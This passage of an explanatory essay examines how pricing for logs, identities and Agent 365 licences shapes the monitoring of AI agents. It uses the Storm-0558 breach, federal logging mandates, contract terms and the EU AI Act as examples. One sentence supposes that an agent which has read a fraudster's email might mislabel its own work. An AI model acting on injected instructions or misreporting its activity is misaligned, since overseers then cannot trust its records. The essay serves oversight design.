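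These amounts are small because the department produces little log data compared with what a big company's log platform handles. At a thousand times the volume, the difference in cost between three agents and thirty would be a noticeable $25,000 a month.

### The break-in that one customer could see

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. It had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let users into their accounts, so it could make its own passes. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, describes how the victims found out.

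The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that looked for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium service. The department had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included that service. Few, if any, of the other victims had done so.

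The Commerce Department learned of the break-in a week later, from Microsoft. Microsoft first reported that on June 21 the hackers had taken Commerce's data, but logs it provided later showed that they had been accessing the data since June 6. Commerce couldn't fully check this itself because the premium logs Microsoft switched on for it covered only activity from then on. Microsoft had not collected earlier logs of this kind for customers without the licence. The British victims also lacked these logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

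So a firm that upgrades its monitoring after a theft may not get any record of it. Microsoft itself lacked the logs to work out how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

The premium licence alone would not have been enough to catch the hackers. State Department staff drew on three years of experience with odd mailbox activity, and they investigated the alert even though the same rule had raised false alarms before. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations analysed the log in detail, and it thought smaller ones would struggle to do so, so some victims might have had the right log and still missed the hackers.

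State's purchase also protected other customers, because its report led Microsoft to investigate and find the other 21 organizations. A customer deciding whether to pay for better logs has little reason to consider the benefit to others, so customers as a group will probably buy too few.

The Board wanted cloud companies to stop selling detailed security logs as part of a paid package. It recommended a minimum standard under which any access to a customer's business data, including by the cloud company, would be logged, and the customer could see the logs at no extra charge for at least six months. Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had already written in *When Tech Vendors Make Important Logging Info Available for Free, Everyone Wins* that charging more for necessary logs was "a recipe for inadequate visibility".

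Microsoft began to expand its free logging in September 2023. In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log that had been premium features. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 days to 180. The break-in may have hastened this change, but it was probably not the only cause, because CISA's director said the agency and Microsoft had been working on it for over a year.

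This is good evidence that price can determine what a victim can see, but it doesn't show whether price affects granularity. None of the victims is known to have merged accounts to save money on logs, and the intruders were people reading mailboxes.

### Do firms drop logs to save money?

In 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, the White House budget office, OMB, required federal agencies to meet new logging standards. By December 2023, 20 of the 23 agencies that congressional auditors examined had missed the deadline for the most advanced standard, and most had not met even the basic one (Government Executive, 2023).

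OMB changed its logging requirements in May 2026. In its new memo, quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), OMB calls retaining vast quantities of logs without clear use "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies must now prioritize the logs that matter most for their risks. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires them to report what percentage of their systems has reached each level of a new scale, which covers system inventory, log collection and log retention.

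This is the strongest evidence from a body that doesn't sell monitoring, but it doesn't isolate the effect of price. The agencies may have missed the deadline for other reasons, and "cost" could include pay for the staff who set up and read the logs as well as suppliers' charges. No published survey by such a body appears to measure how many private firms drop logs to save money, or how many drop records of AI agents in particular.

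Official guidance treats selective logging as normal. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to choose logs by balancing security against cost, and to remove unneeded fields before the logs enter the SIEM platform. It accepts that an organization may, after assessing the risks, collect logs from only some of its desktop computers. It suggests that organizations new to this work keep security and administrative records for at least a year and background records for 90 days.

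If a tenth of the log volume in the three-agent example were important records, such as changes to bank details, following that advice would cut the storage bill by about two-thirds, from $13.20 to $4.29. But the email that led to a change might count as a background record and be deleted after 90 days, while the record of the change was kept.

The Directorate finds that security teams collect too many records more often than too few, which produces so many false alarms that staff may miss a real alarm. A charge that makes a firm discard records it would never have used could therefore improve its monitoring.

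How the department chooses which records to keep matters more when a firm has many agents. Suppose it keeps the complete record of each agent instance with a probability of one half. If a case passes through two instances, the department has both records 25% of the time. If a case passes through seven, the department has all seven records less than 1% of the time. The department could avoid this by selecting half its cases at random and keeping every record with those case numbers. It would then have a complete history of each selected case, however many agents worked on it. It should still keep every record of a risky action, such as a payment, because a random half of the cases would miss half the thefts.

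### What the free tier of Agent 365 leaves out

Microsoft charges for Agent 365 per human user but gives all its cloud customers some functions for free. The table summarises the two lists in Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026).

| Task | Included with a Microsoft cloud subscription | Needs an Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Agent identities, the registry, discovery of AI software on employees' computers | Syncing agents from other platforms into the registry, a map of agents |
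| Reviewing activity | Basic usage figures, audit logs | Advanced usage figures, some audit logs |
| Managing agents | Approving, blocking, deleting and reassigning them by hand | Lifecycle rules, automated actions, limits on tools |
| Protecting data | None listed | Data loss prevention, sensitivity labels, retention rules for agents' data |
| Stopping attacks | Blocking unapproved agents on employees' computers | Threat detection and investigation, sign-in rules that respond to risk |

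"Audit logs and eDiscovery for agent activity" appears in both lists, and Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. (eDiscovery means searching a firm's records for a legal case or investigation.) A firm that relies on the free logs should find out which events they contain and how long Microsoft keeps them.

If the finance department were on the free tier, an investigator could probably identify the supplier agent and find some record of its changes. But Microsoft's threat detection wouldn't warn anyone before Thursday's payment, and nobody could use Microsoft's threat-hunting tools to look for other agents that had behaved the same way. The department also couldn't use Agent 365's data loss prevention to stop an agent from sending out suppliers' records.

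The free registry may be incomplete as well. Syncing agents from other vendors' platforms is a paid function, so a customer without a licence might not see an agent that its sales team built with Salesforce. Microsoft is also giving agents from connected platforms an identity in its own directory, and planned to finish extending this to platforms from OpenAI, ServiceNow, UiPath and others in December 2026. On some connected platforms, administrators can also see what somebody asked an agent to do, which tools it called and whether it succeeded.

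Vendors can start charging for monitoring that customers previously got at no extra charge. Customers with certain other Microsoft security products had been able to discover agents built with Copilot Studio or Foundry and receive alerts about threats to them. Microsoft said that from July 1, 2026, those functions would require an Agent 365 licence, and that it would disable them for customers without one. Even for customers who already paid for Agent 365, any real-time protection rule set to block an agent's behaviour would stop blocking on that date until they set it up again under a new system. A busy administrator could easily have missed this and assumed that the rule still worked.

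A firm without a licence has other options. *Agent 365 Not Necessarily Required for Agent Governance* (2026), from the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, points out that some governance features predate Agent 365 and remain available outside it. A firm with skilled enough staff could also copy its free audit logs to its own platform and write alerts, as the State Department did.

Because the licence covers a person, the paywall affects how many agents a firm runs less than whether it monitors them closely. It could also affect whose permissions the agents use. According to one answer in the August 2026 FAQ, every employee who lets an agent use their own access needs a licence. For an agent with its own access, such as one that answers human resources questions, only the agent's owner, sponsor or manager needs one.

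On that reading, licences for the 500 employees in the earlier expenses example would cost $7,500 a month if the agent used delegated access and $15 if it had its own access. The Copilot seat created the opposite incentive, making delegated access cheaper for some agents. Another answer in the same FAQ requires a licence for anyone who interacts with an agent that uses premium features, which would remove the saving from giving the agent its own access. A firm would have to ask Microsoft which answer applies.

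### Free identities and free logs

Making identities and basic logs free is the simplest way to stop oversight charges from discouraging the use of separate agents. A department could then give each of thirty agents its own account without paying more than it would for three.

Free logs can still be expensive to use. In *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, Casey Kahsen (2024), a security specialist at Microsoft, warned US agencies receiving the wider free logging that it could increase the data flowing into their own log platforms by up to ten times, and told them to plan for the expense. At $5 per gigabyte, an agency that had been copying 10 gigabytes of these logs to its own platform each month could see its monthly charge rise from $50 to $500. It could avoid this by leaving the logs with Microsoft, which stores them for 180 days, but then it couldn't easily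 compare them with records from other systems.

Some free logs also record nothing until somebody turns them on. By default, Microsoft did not log two types of event that record what people search for in email and shared files, although Kahsen described them as critical for spotting intruders.

Small firms can save on the platform as well. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends Logging Made Easy, a free tool from CISA that collects logs in one place and helps detect threats. The firm still needs someone to install it and respond to its alerts.

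Free identities give nobody a financial reason to delete unused agents, and neither do seat licences. The vendor also decides what counts as basic, as the July change to Agent 365 shows.

### Flat agreements

Under a flat enterprise agreement, a firm pays a fixed fee for monitoring, regardless of how many agents it runs or how much they log. The firm therefore has no reason to merge agents or shorten their log entries to save on monitoring.

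A flat fee has to cover what the supplier expects customers to use, so it is a poor deal for light users. If a supplier replaced its charge of $5 per gigabyte with a flat $80 a month, the department could go from three agents to thirty at no extra cost, but with three it would pay $25 a month more than before.

Many agreements that seem to have a flat price also depend on some unit. The price of Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365, depends on the number of employees but not the number of agents. A log platform with an annual allowance has a flat price only until the firm uses up the allowance, so a firm close to the limit in November might drop logs to avoid buying more.

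The supplier can also raise the fee at renewal if usage has grown. By then, the firm may depend on alerts and reports that work only on that supplier's platform. The Directorate warns that relying heavily on one vendor can create a single point of failure, and that a platform may have difficulty taking in logs from other vendors' products. The second problem would affect a department whose agents run on several companies' systems.

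### Separate accounts for one merged agent

A firm that has good reasons to merge its agents can still track the cost of each job separately. It attaches a tag, such as "matching", "payments" or "supplier email", to every run and log entry, then adds up the charges for each tag. For example, the tags might split a merged agent's monthly bill of $1,000 into $600 for matching, $300 for supplier email and $100 for payments. If the cost of supplier email doubled the next month, the manager responsible for it could see the increase and ask why. Without the tags, the firm would see only a 30% rise in the total bill.

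Tags help with accountability but do not change the incentive to merge agents, since the software supplier still charges for a merged agent as one. They also do not restrict the agent, so a run tagged "supplier email" can send a payment if the account allows it.

The tags also have to be right. The software that starts each run should apply them, because an agent that has read a fraudster's email might mislabel its own work. Some costs, such as the cost of processing the instructions that the agent reads on every run, belong to no single job, so the firm has to divide them by an arbitrary rule.

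Charging each team for its own logs can encourage teams to record too little. If the supplier team pays for its agent's logs from its own budget, it saves money by recording less, and the payments team may suffer the consequences. The firm could instead pay for all logs centrally and show each team what its logs cost. Teams would have less reason to avoid waste, but the firm would still have the information needed to find it.

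### Contract terms on logs

When a vendor runs the agents, the buyer may need a contractual right to the logs. After the Storm-0558 break-in, the Commerce Department asked Microsoft for the additional logs that Microsoft's staff had used to track the hackers. It received only some of them, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the gaps prevented a complete assessment.

A useful clause would specify which events the vendor must record from the first day, before anything goes wrong, and how long it must keep the records. The Board's six months would be a reasonable minimum. The clause would also set a deadline for handing over the records and rule out extra charges during an investigation. After the changes to Agent 365, a buyer might ask for several months' notice before the vendor moves a security function to a more expensive licence.

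US agencies particularly need such terms because OMB requires agencies to give CISA their logs when they know or suspect that someone has compromised a federal network, and they can't do this if their supplier didn't keep the logs.

Large customers can negotiate these rights more easily than small ones, which usually have to accept standard terms. Vendors may also refuse to release logs that mix several customers' data. If a vendor breaks the promise, the buyer will probably discover it only during an incident, when compensation would not restore the missing records.

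### Legal duties

Legal duties apply however the supplier charges. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. The people who oversee these systems must have the training and authority to do so. A sponsor responsible for 2,000 agents would struggle to meet the oversight requirement if the agents were part of a high-risk system.

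The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act treats screening job applicants as a high-risk use, unlike the supplier agent's work. If a firm merged its supplier agent with one that screens applicants, the Act's duties would probably cover all the merged agent's work, including routine emails about payment dates. The firm would then have a reason to keep the two agents separate, even if a per-agent charge made merging them cheaper.

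A legal duty to keep logs doesn't provide the money for them, either. The federal agencies missed their deadline, and OMB eventually relaxed the requirement. A private firm facing fines might try harder, but it would still have to find the money and staff.

Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk can also depend on how a firm divides the work. The Act exempts some otherwise high-risk systems if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision that someone else makes, unless they profile people. A firm that split its recruitment software into thirty agents might describe most of them as preparatory. Regulators could then treat the thirty as one system, much as window tax assessors counted all the flats in a building together.
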